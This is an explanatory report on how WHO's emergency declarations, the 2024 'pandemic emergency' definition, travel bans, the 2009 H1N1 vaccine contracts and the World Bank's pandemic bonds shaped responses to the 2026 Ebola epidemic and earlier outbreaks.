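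Whether the bans broke Article 43 depends on who decides the "appropriate level of health protection", which the article does not specify. A measure is too strict if a milder one would achieve that level, so a government that will accept almost no risk of an imported case can argue that only a ban is enough, particularly when there is no vaccine. Khabook replies that studies of past outbreaks found that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease without preventing it, and that the effect soon wears off unless countries also test people and trace contacts. Delay has some value to a country that uses the time to prepare, but it is a weaker reason for a ban that starts more than six months into an epidemic, as Kuwait's did.

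Kuwait's choice of countries was also hard to defend. Uganda had its outbreak under control by August, and WHO's mid-November update covers the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Nigeria. Kuwait's ban includes Uganda and South Sudan but not Kenya or Nigeria.

WHO could only try to persuade governments to change their travel restrictions. On 31 May Tedros urged them to reconsider, according to Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*, and the United Arab Emirates announced its ban five days later. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Congolese health minister, Roger Kamba, called the bans "discriminatory", and that another minister said their government was negotiating with Washington to end the American ban early.

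### The price of reporting

Uganda's experience shows why a government might hesitate to report. It confirmed two cases in Kampala on 15 and 16 May, both in people who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The declaration came the next day, and within the following two days the United States, Jordan and Bahrain had closed their borders to travellers from Uganda. By 22 May neither patient was known to have infected anyone else.

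The bans also affected countries beyond those that imposed them. On 29 May the Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport. The Netherlands had not banned travellers from Uganda, but other countries' rules applied to airline crews who had recently been there. Brussels Airlines kept flying but had to rearrange its crews' schedules, because the United States would refuse entry to staff who had been in Uganda or the Democratic Republic of the Congo within 21 days. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), Tedros said on a visit to Kampala in June that Uganda was reporting openly, and that the restrictions hurt its economy while doing little against the disease.

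An official in another country who has just learned of a suspicious case can see that the harm arrives within days, however well the country handles the outbreak. South Sudan also faced the bans, although WHO's declaration in May and its August and November reports do not list it among the countries with cases. Khabook argues that blanket bans discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks openly, a problem the drafters of the 2005 rules had tried to prevent.

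His argument fits the 2019 survey in which a third of focal points named damage to tourism or trade as a concern. But nobody has shown that a government hid a case because of the 2026 bans, and successful concealment would leave little evidence. Uganda kept reporting. WHO also learned of cases in Kenya and Nigeria, whose governments had months to see what had happened to Uganda. Fear of bans may do more to slow reports than to stop them, since a ministry can spend extra days on its assessment without openly breaking any rule.

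### The definition of a pandemic emergency

The 2024 amendments gave WHO no power over travel bans. The higher level that they added, the pandemic emergency, is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within multiple countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
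3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including disruption to travel and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action, in which whole governments and societies take part.

Only a communicable disease can cause a pandemic emergency, so a chemical or radiological accident can qualify only as a PHEIC. The words "to and within" exclude a disease that travellers carry to many countries without starting outbreaks there. The health-system condition applies to "those States", meaning the countries in the first condition, so collapsing hospitals in one country do not meet it.

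The first three conditions include the phrase "or is at high risk of", so a forecast can be enough for the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals in several countries are full. When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, nearly all known cases were in China, but WHO already rated the global risk as high. The new definition could plausibly have covered COVID-19 that day.

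The definition of a pandemic emergency gives no probability or time period for "high risk", and no thresholds for "wide", "substantial" or "enhanced". The final condition has no risk clause and is stricter than its PHEIC equivalent, because the event must actually require a coordinated response, not just "potentially" require one.

The four conditions tend to be met together, so requiring all four is not much stricter than requiring one. A virus that spreads widely in many countries will usually strain hospitals and disrupt economies too, so whether an event qualifies depends mostly on the condition on spread. The condition on disruption is the easiest to meet, because governments can cause the disruption themselves. Border closures count as disruption to travel and trade even when WHO has advised against them.

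Under Article 12(4 bis), the Director-General must now separately decide whether each PHEIC is also a pandemic emergency, after considering the same five matters as for the PHEIC itself. The paragraph does not provide for another 48-hour consultation with the affected state. A pandemic emergency is a kind of PHEIC, and Article 12(5) refers to whether an event still meets "the relevant definition", so the Director-General could end the pandemic emergency while keeping the PHEIC.

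### Why states added a level above the PHEIC

Before the amendments, "pandemic" had no legal meaning in the IHR. Tedros declared a PHEIC, the highest alarm the rules then provided for, six weeks before he called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but much of the public took the later statement as the alarm. Habibi and colleagues explain the new level as a response to concerns that WHO lacked the authority to declare a pandemic. They add that it could trigger duties under a future treaty.

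Some governments proposed regional emergencies, and the United States wanted an "intermediate public health alert" for events that called for more attention but did not meet the definition of a PHEIC. Supporters of such levels argued that a single threshold makes a Director-General choose between declaring a full emergency and issuing no formal alert, so one who is in doubt tends to wait. A milder alert might also come earlier and provoke fewer border closures. But governments might close their borders at the lower alert too, and the closures would then happen earlier.

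States dropped these proposals and kept the single threshold for a first alarm. WHO already grades its warnings in other ways. Its May 2026 recommendations gave different advice to three groups of countries, based on ratings of national, regional and global risk. Africa also has a regional alarm outside the IHR, the Public Health Emergency of Continental Security. According to IPPS, Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, was consulting its advisers on whether to declare one over Ebola when the PHEIC began.

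Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments. Four had until March 2026 because they had earlier rejected a change that shortened the deadlines. The new text could take effect for them only on 19 September 2026 or later, a year after it did for the others. The older text still applies to the eleven states that rejected the amendments, and "pandemic emergency" has no legal meaning for them. The Director-General can still declare one, and the rejections have changed little in practice so far because most of the new duties during an emergency fall on WHO.

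### Why the 2026 epidemic stayed below the higher level

The Ebola epidemic is the first real test of the new definition. When Tedros declared the PHEIC, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones. WHO counted 11,613 confirmed cases there by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. Xinhua put the totals a week later at more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths. The epidemic was still classified as a PHEIC, not a pandemic emergency.

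WHO's declaration of 17 May gives detailed reasons for calling the event a PHEIC, including the lack of a vaccine, the deaths of health workers and the cases in Kampala, but no reasons for finding that it was not a pandemic emergency. The Emergency Committee agreed with Tedros on both questions on 19 May, and the next day he told reporters that the risk was high nationally and regionally but low globally. In August, according to WHO, the committee called the epidemic's continuing growth and geographic spread a matter of "grave concern", but Tedros again found, in line with its advice, that the criteria for a pandemic emergency were not met. In November he decided that the PHEIC should continue and did not raise the level.

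Three of the four conditions were arguably met, at least in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the 720 people who died there in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 died outside treatment centres, which suggests the health system was beyond its capacity. There was clear disruption, with cancelled flights and entry bans abroad, and Uganda's government had postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people. WHO said from the beginning that the response needed international coordination.

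The condition on spread was different, because the virus reached several countries but sustained spread was largely confined to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026), with data to 23 August, covers Uganda and France as well as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it counts 5,584 confirmed cases. Outbreaks elsewhere stayed small or ended. Uganda controlled its outbreak by the summer, and by mid-November both Kenya and Nigeria had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring theirs over.

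It is harder to say whether the epidemic was "at high risk of" spreading widely. WHO rated the regional risk as high in May, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's neighbours are "multiple States", so on a literal reading the condition was arguably met in the first week. Tedros's explanation suggests that a pandemic emergency requires a high risk to the whole world, not just to the region. That fits the ordinary meaning of "pandemic", but the definition does not contain the word "global", and WHO has not explained how it interprets "wide".

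The definition of a pandemic emergency does not mention the number of cases, so an epidemic can become very large and deadly without reaching that level. This reserves the term for diseases that threaten most countries at once. It also means that WHO has to say an epidemic is not a pandemic emergency while asking for help, and donors may take that as reassurance.

### What the new level triggers

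At present, declaring a pandemic emergency triggers almost nothing beyond the effects of a PHEIC. The articles on temporary recommendations, on sharing information and on help from WHO apply to a PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". The new Article 13(8) does too. It requires WHO to work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" to medicines, vaccines and other products. WHO must assess what countries need and publish the results. On request, it must also give a government the technical file on a product within 30 days, if the manufacturer agrees. Habibi and colleagues warn that this may prove "a poisoned chalice", because WHO has this duty but lacks the power to settle disputes over patents, prices and purchasing power.

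The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to attach further consequences to a pandemic emergency. It provides for a system in which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers share what they make in return. If the Director-General determined under Article 12(4 bis) that there was a pandemic emergency, these companies would have to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, at least half of it as a donation. This requirement would not apply to an epidemic that remained a PHEIC, like Ebola in 2026, though the treaty's annex could provide for other benefits.

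Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, which sets out how the exchange will work. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of supplies in return for their samples, while countries with large drug industries worry about burdens on research and companies. An eighth round of talks ended on 18 September 2026 with progress but no final text, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). On 2 November Tedros was still pressing governments to complete the agreement, according to Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026). Once the annex is adopted, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

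## Triggers tied to automatic action: influenza in 2009 and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Under the Pandemic Agreement, one official's declaration would oblige companies to supply vaccines. Two earlier arrangements also linked an alarm directly to spending. In 2009, WHO's announcement of an influenza pandemic activated vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance. From 2017 to 2020, investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds stood to lose money if an epidemic met a set of numerical conditions.

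### Two alarms over one virus

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus that had caused outbreaks in Mexico and the United States. The vaccine contracts depended instead on WHO's scale of pandemic phases, which came from its influenza planning guidance, not from the IHR. The latest version was dated the same day as the PHEIC. The table shows the last three of the six phases, as the IHR Review Committee reproduced them in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

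| Phase | What the virus must have done | Estimated probability of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spread from person to person well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Medium to high |
| 5 | Caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | High to certain |
| 6 | Done the same in at least one country in another WHO region | Pandemic in progress |

The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, so in principle a new flu virus that caused nothing worse than a cold could have reached phase 6.

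WHO had moved to phase 5 by the end of April, but it waited six weeks before moving to phase 6. Outside the Americas, it had counted 129 confirmed cases in Japan, 103 in Spain and 102 in the United Kingdom by 18 May. Chan could wait because phase 6 required "sustained" and "community-level" spread, and case counts alone do not show whether a virus is spreading through a community or only among travellers and their contacts, though the world was arguably already in phase 6. On 11 June, with cases in more than 70 countries, the Emergency Committee unanimously advised her to move to phase 6, and she announced the start of a pandemic.

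Officials tried to explain that the alarm reflected the virus's geographic spread. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's response, told reporters shortly before the declaration that phase 6 "does not mean that the severity of the situation has increased". He conceded that people would naturally expect a higher number to mean more danger. Chan said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

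### How phase 6 led to vaccine orders

Manufacturers grow most flu vaccine in chicken eggs, and producing a new vaccine takes months. A government that waits until a pandemic is clearly severe may find that others have already bought the supply. Some governments had therefore signed advance-purchase agreements, and in some of these the declaration of phase 6 activated the order.

Under WHO's guidance, each country was also supposed to carry out its national pandemic plan at phase 6. About 74 percent of countries had such a plan when the pandemic began. Planners had prepared mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which kills about 60 percent of people with a confirmed infection. Most people infected with the 2009 virus did not need hospital care. The phase scale did not account for this difference in severity, so phase 6 triggered plans written for a much deadlier virus.

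The first vaccines arrived about five months after governments ordered them. Yields were low at first, and by the time supplies grew, the public in some countries had lost interest. Planners had expected each person to need two doses, but tests showed that one protected most people, so a country that had ordered two doses for everyone would have had half its order left over even if every resident had been vaccinated. An editorial in the medical journal BMJ, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, described France and the United Kingdom as trying to undo contracts and sell unused vaccine. It cited an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines. Many poorer countries had little or no vaccine during the pandemic. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries.

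### The charges against WHO

In June 2010 two investigations accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' links to industry. The BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism carried out one. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, carried out the other, and the British MP Paul Flynn wrote its report.

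Part of the suspicion came from a change in how WHO described pandemics. One of its web pages had said that they cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In 2009 WHO altered some of its online documents, without notice or explanation, to match its official definition, which depended only on spread. Critics concluded that WHO had loosened its criteria so that it could declare a pandemic over a mild virus.

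WHO had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. It said it wanted to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy meant nobody could check whether the people advising on phase 6 had ties to vaccine makers.

In the BMJ investigation *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, Cohen and Carter (2010) reported that key advisers who had helped WHO plan for a pandemic had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance they wrote, and that WHO had never publicly disclosed this. Cohen and Carter also quoted Gerd Gigerenzer, a risk communication specialist at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, who said there was no scientific basis for WHO's estimate that two billion people were likely to catch the virus.

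Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, criticised WHO and European and national health authorities. The full Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) backed his conclusions on 24 June 2010 by 60 votes to one, with one abstention (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*, 2010). In its statement on the vote, PACE (2010) complained of a "waste of large sums of public money" and said that WHO had "vastly overrated" the pandemic's seriousness.

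Chan denied in a letter that commercial interests had influenced her "for one second" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). The science journalist Declan Butler defended the advisers in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, calling the suspicion unsubstantiated and saying the press had treated it as a major scandal.

### What the Review Committee found

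WHO's own Review Committee on the pandemic, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It also rejected the charge that WHO had rushed to phase 6 to activate the contracts, because WHO had waited until community spread in several regions was beyond doubt.

The Director-General had convened this review, and its members at first included John Mackenzie, who had chaired the Emergency Committee and later resigned from the review. But the review committee held its hearings in public, read WHO's internal documents and took evidence from critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor. Its finding does not rule out commercial influence, which can be hard to detect in documents and interviews. The six-week wait is stronger evidence against such influence, since an official who wanted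 to help vaccine makers could have declared phase 6 earlier.

The Review Committee agreed with several of the other complaints, saying that WHO had invited suspicion by changing its wording without explanation and had been slow to admit its part in the confusion. The change did not make phase 6 easier to reach, because the phase rules already ignored severity. But people who had read that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths reasonably took the word "pandemic" as a forecast of mass deaths.

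Five Emergency Committee members and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, and published them and the members' names only in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. The review criticised this delay. It also found that WHO had consulted only some of the committee when it moved from phase 4 to phase 5, and had been wrong to stop routine press conferences after declaring phase 6.

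The review argued that WHO's handling of severity should be judged by what was known at the time. A study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals found that 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, about five times later estimates. Severity remained very uncertain through the middle of 2009, well after governments had to order vaccine.

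The evidence in June 2009 was mixed. A month before phase 6, WHO had written on its website that the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people outside Mexico. A government free to choose could reasonably have ordered vaccine on this evidence, perhaps in smaller amounts or with an option to cancel, but a contract that took effect at phase 6 left less room for that choice.

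### How many people died

Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but the true toll was much higher. In a CDC-led modelling study, Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that the virus killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400. They attributed 201,200 of these deaths to respiratory disease and the rest to heart disease. By comparison, WHO estimates that seasonal flu causes 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths in a typical year.

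The death toll was therefore no higher than in an ordinary flu season, but the victims were much younger. In the United States, 87 percent of those who died were under 65. Compared with a typical season, the risk of death was seven times higher for children and twelve times higher for working-age adults. A severity rule based only on total deaths would have missed this, while one based on years of life lost would have rated the pandemic considerably worse than seasonal flu.

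### What changed after 2009

In 2011 the World Health Assembly urged governments to support the review's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. One recommendation was to disclose the names and interests of Emergency Committee members when WHO proposed to appoint them. WHO has since published members' names while committees were still at work, as Article 49 now requires.

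The review also called the six-phase scale needlessly complex and suggested three phases instead. WHO's 2013 interim guidance set out four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO told governments to base their actions on their own risk assessments, and no longer expected them to act when the global phase changed. It also separated the phases from the declaration of a PHEIC.

Fineberg's committee wanted WHO to measure severity and give the result to decision-makers, rather than include severity in the definition of a pandemic. It also recommended making these assessments for every flu epidemic, so that officials would have practice and a baseline when a pandemic came. In 2017 WHO published a method that rates how easily a flu virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services and society.

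These reforms changed WHO's part in linking alerts to spending, but WHO cannot stop a government from signing a contract that takes effect when the Director-General uses a certain word. The 2024 definition of a pandemic emergency reduces the risk of repeating 2009, because it requires that health systems be overwhelmed or at high risk of it. But a forecast is enough to meet the definition, and officials looking at the Mexican hospital data in June 2009 could have concluded that the risk was high.

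Fineberg's committee also proposed a fund of at least $100 million that WHO could draw on during a declared PHEIC if it had an approved spending plan. Governments had not created such a fund when Ebola struck West Africa in 2014, and money was slow to arrive.

### How the pandemic bonds worked

Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, wanted cash ready before the next epidemic. The Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 and sold its bonds in 2017. It modelled them on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors lend money for a fixed term at a high interest rate. If the specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of what they lent, and the money pays for the response. Otherwise they get their money back.

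For the PEF's "insurance window", the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that pay out on the same conditions. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), Australia, Germany and Japan supported the facility, and donors paid $107.2 million in premiums. The PEF also had a "cash window", a smaller pot of donors' money that a steering body could release at its discretion.

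| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New pandemic influenza and coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Modelled chance of some payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |

The interest rates are from *Pandemic bonds* (2021), an explainer by the UK Government Actuary's Department. Other sources give rates 0.4 percentage points higher. The modelled chances are from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a record of the deal in the trade publication Artemis.

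For a coronavirus, the epidemic had to meet all of these conditions at the same time:

- at least 250 cases on a rolling count
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation for more than 20 percent of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the Bank's borrowing countries

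Class A required 2,500 deaths and Class B 250, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Other diseases had their own figures. For influenza, laboratories had to confirm at least 5,000 infections within 42 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The United States alone had reported 5,123 confirmed H1N1 cases by 18 May 2009, so the 2009 pandemic would have met this condition even though it was mild for most patients.

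The Bank appointed AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company in Boston, to apply the rules using case and death counts from WHO. The conditions filled much of a 386-page prospectus.

### Why the bonds did not pay for Ebola

The Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed almost 2,300 people, was the kind of crisis that had inspired the PEF. When the bonds went on sale, a World Bank official said the facility could have raised $100 million by July 2014, three months before money on that scale began to reach West Africa (Reuters, *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*, 2017).

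The epidemic easily met the condition on deaths. Artemis reported that by December 2018 it had passed the level at which Class B investors would lose 30 percent of their money. By June 2019, with almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, it had passed the level for a 60 percent loss, which would have released $57 million from the bonds alone.

The condition on cross-border spread blocked the payout because it required 20 deaths in a second country. Ebola reached Uganda in June 2019, when an infected family crossed the border to seek treatment, but only four people died there. The prospectus left investors unsure whether a body carried across the border would count. The epidemic also had to pass the growth test, and AIR never announced that it had.

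Under this rule, containing the disease made a payout less likely. Uganda's quick response kept deaths low, which helped keep investors' money out of the Congolese response. Where the deaths occurred also mattered more than their number. Under the coronavirus thresholds, an epidemic that killed 230 people in one country and 20 in its neighbour would have met the conditions on deaths and spread, but one that killed 2,300 in the first country and four in the second would not.

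The Bank used the discretionary cash window instead, paying $11.4 million for an earlier Ebola outbreak in the country in 2018 and $50 million for this larger one in 2019. The second payment was nearly as much as the bonds would have paid at the 60 percent level.

Olga Jonas, who had worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, including as an economist specialising in pandemics, called the scheme "designed to fail" in *Pandemic bonds* (2019) and argued that it had drained money away from the Congolese response. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, reply that the bonds worked as written, since the Bank had meant them for epidemics in several countries. They think critics should have asked whether that was the right aim. This is fair to the designers, but the Bank had promoted the PEF as the remedy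 for slow Ebola funding, and few donors or affected governments would have expected the payout to depend on where people died.

### When the bonds paid for COVID-19

COVID-19 met the conditions one at a time, over about two months.

| Condition | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|
| Deaths in borrowing countries | By late February 2020, when China had more than 2,700 |
| 20 deaths in a second country | About 27 February, when Iran's government reported 26 |
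| 12 weeks since the start | About 24 March, counting from 31 December |
| Growth | 31 March, according to a report dated 16 April |

The 12-week rule meant that the bonds could not have paid out before late March, however fast the virus spread. The growth test added more delay. AIR compared each week's data with the next week's and reported three days after the second week ended. Its first report, on 9 April, found that growth was not positive. Artemis suggested that this could be because China, which borrows from the World Bank, was bringing its epidemic under control. Falling numbers in China could have cancelled out rising numbers in poorer countries.

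The second report found that growth had been positive since 31 March. By the time of that report, nearly 150,000 people had died worldwide, and 11 weeks had passed since the Director-General declared a PHEIC. On 27 April the steering body divided the money among 64 countries, which had received all of it by 30 September.

The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million in the insurance window. Class B paid out in full, contributing $150 million. Class A could lose only 16.67 percent of its value for a coronavirus, which added $45.84 million. The 64 countries received an average of about $3 million each, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

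In the Bank's defence, its poorest member countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the last condition was met, or 0.62 percent of the world total, so by that measure the money came early in their epidemics. Conor Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, points out that 59 of these countries were already reporting cases by then, and adds in *The future of pandemic financing* that a slightly different path of reported cases might have failed the growth test.

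### Rules that nobody can bend

Critics attacked the scheme's cost as well as its timing. Investors earned $96 million in interest before they lost their money. Jonas argued that the Bank already had billions of dollars in emergency funds and did not need to pay investors for more. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary whom Kim had quoted when he first presented the scheme, called it "a dumb idea" in a private email and compared it to insuring his toaster. Two researchers at the London School of Economics concluded that the PEF had not delivered on its promise of swift funding, according to LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019).

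Supporters say that investors will not risk money unless they know exactly what conditions would make them lose it. Meenan writes that they require a "watertight, objective" and legally binding description of those conditions. If a committee could decide that an epidemic was bad enough, investors would have to guess how it would vote, and they would charge more for the uncertainty. The Bank itself also preferred a formula because it wanted to avoid political arguments over who should receive money.

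The simplest alternative would have been to tie the bonds to a PHEIC. Investors would then have paid for COVID-19 in early 2020 and for the Congolese epidemic, which became a PHEIC in July 2019. But such a bond would have been hard to price, as Madhav and colleagues explain, because a declaration depends on judgment and politics. It could also affect the decision to declare, especially if the agency that makes the declaration also receives the money. WHO was one of the organisations that the PEF paid, so a Director-General who declared an emergency would have been releasing money to WHO itself, and after 2009 many people would have suspected a financial motive.

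The formula still left room for human influence. Governments supply the case and death counts, and a government may lack the laboratories to confirm cases or prefer to keep its numbers low. In theory, a country could also delay control measures while it waited for a payout, although Madhav and colleagues think it more plausible that the prospect of money would lead it to look harder for cases.

The PEF's payout conditions were precise but hard to check. Madhav and colleagues say a good trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. They find that the PEF fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of verification. Outsiders could not readily repeat the growth calculation because the method and data were hard to obtain. Meenan suspects that the designers included the growth test to make payouts rarer and so reduce the premiums. He doubts that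 investors asked for it, since it also made the bonds harder for them to understand.

The Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, and it closed the PEF in April 2021. In *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, Clarke, director of the Centre for Disaster Protection, called the decision a major step backwards. He wanted more finance arranged in advance.

### Comparing the two failures

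The 2009 influenza outbreak was a pandemic under the definition of phase 6, but that definition depended only on geographic spread and left out severity, which mattered most for deciding how much vaccine to buy. The PEF's designers instead required many conditions to be met at once. Each added condition reduces the chance of paying for a minor outbreak, but it also adds another way for a serious epidemic to fail to qualify, or to qualify late.

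The errors also hurt different people. In 2009 taxpayers in rich countries paid for vaccine they did not use. When the bonds did not pay out for Ebola, the people fighting the epidemic went without the money, while investors kept theirs and continued to earn interest. This may explain why the conditions were so strict, since investors were involved when the Bank designed the bonds and wanted payouts to be rare.

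Adding a severity condition to phase 6 could have delayed the vaccine even further, because governments needed to order it by the middle of 2009, before reliable estimates of severity were available. With a deadlier virus, that delay could have been disastrous. The bonds were slow to pay out in 2020 because they also required firm evidence first.

A single threshold can also trigger action too late to be useful. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah virus, which spreads to people from bats. Forty people catch it. Nineteen die within three weeks, twenty recover, and the last patient dies a week later, so the policy pays only once the outbreak is over.

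Committing money in stages can reduce these problems. An early alarm could release a small sum or reserve a place in the vaccine queue, and a later decision based on better evidence could confirm or cancel the rest. The PEF came close to this by keeping a flexible cash window beside its rigid insurance window, and the money that helped against Ebola came from the cash window.

Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched its First Response Fund in June 2024. The fund offers up to $500 million within days of a PHEIC or a pandemic declaration, but a Gavi committee takes the final decision on spending. This avoids both an automatic order for a mild disease and a payout missed because the death count is 16 short. Madhav and colleagues warn that it also makes funding less predictable, because a government planning for an epidemic cannot be sure that the committee will pay.

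## Ebola in 2014, 2019 and 2026: when the emergency was declared and why

Directors-General have declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over Ebola three times, more often than over any other disease and under the same definition each time. In 2014 Margaret Chan did so 138 days after WHO announced the outbreak in West Africa. Her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, took 350 days to declare one over the epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, and two days to declare one over the 2026 epidemic.

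| | West Africa | Eastern DR Congo, 2018–2020 | DR Congo and Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak announced | 23 March 2014 | 1 August 2018 | 15 May 2026 |
| Known at about that time | 49 cases, 29 deaths | 26 suspected cases, 20 deaths | 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths |
| First committee meeting | 6–7 August 2014 | 17 October 2018 | 19 May 2026 |
| Known by then | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths | 216 cases, 139 deaths | 51 confirmed and almost 600 suspected cases, 139 suspected deaths |
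| Declaration | 8 August 2014 | 17 July 2019 | 17 May 2026 |
| Known by then | As at the first meeting | About 2,500 cases, nearly 1,700 deaths | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases |
| Final or latest count | About 28,600 cases, 11,300 deaths | 3,470 cases, 2,287 deaths | 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 deaths (17 November) |

These counts are only roughly comparable. The West African figures include suspected cases, those for 2018 to 2020 are mostly confirmed and probable cases, and the latest 2026 figure covers only confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

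The number of days is also a poor measure of how early in an epidemic the declaration came. Tedros declared the 2026 emergency within two days, but WHO already knew of about five times as many cases as when it announced the West African outbreak.

### West Africa, March to August 2014

The West African epidemic probably began in a village in southern Guinea in December 2013, and nobody identified the virus for three months. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014 in a two-sentence update on its website. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and memos that show how much WHO's staff knew in the weeks that followed, and described them in CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

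On 25 March staff told WHO's Africa director that the virus was new to Guinea, that health workers were dying, and that there were reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Such an event is unusual and threatens other states, which meets most of the definition of a PHEIC. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a study of the aid effort in Liberia, therefore argues that the event met the legal conditions in March.

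 That is easier to see in hindsight, since earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and health workers had contained them.

By mid-April 2014, at least 100 people had died in Guinea. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to Geneva that staff were seeing "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. WHO sent Pierre Formenty to the region, where he found patients all over the capital, Conakry, with no known link to other cases. He concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden. A WHO spokesman had told reporters earlier that month that the outbreak was no different from previous ones.

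In June the epidemic passed the previous record of 425 cases, set in Uganda in 2000, which made the case for an emergency much harder to dismiss. On 4 June Lucien Manga, a scientist at WHO, reported that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring one. Sylvie Briand, who headed the department for epidemic diseases, replied that a declaration would not help to control the disease and might harm the countries involved. On 10 June she, Keiji Fukuda and others warned Chan in a memo that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

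The objection to convening a committee did the most to prolong the delay. Almost all of the 138 days passed before the committee first met, on 6 August. Chan received its advice and declared the emergency within two days.

Events in July made it harder to delay a declaration. CDC activated its emergency operations centre for Ebola on 9 July. Later that month a sick traveller flew from Liberia to Nigeria, and on 30 July Joanne Liu, the international president of Doctors Without Borders, urged Chan in person to declare an emergency.

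### WHO's explanation and the inquiries

WHO denied that politics had influenced the decision. In CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*, WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that people had misinterpreted the leaked documents. According to WHO's internal talking points, people crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone so freely that cases in all three did not show a wider danger, and WHO had waited to see whether countries without such constant movement were at risk. On this account, the event became an international emergency only when the traveller reached Nigeria.

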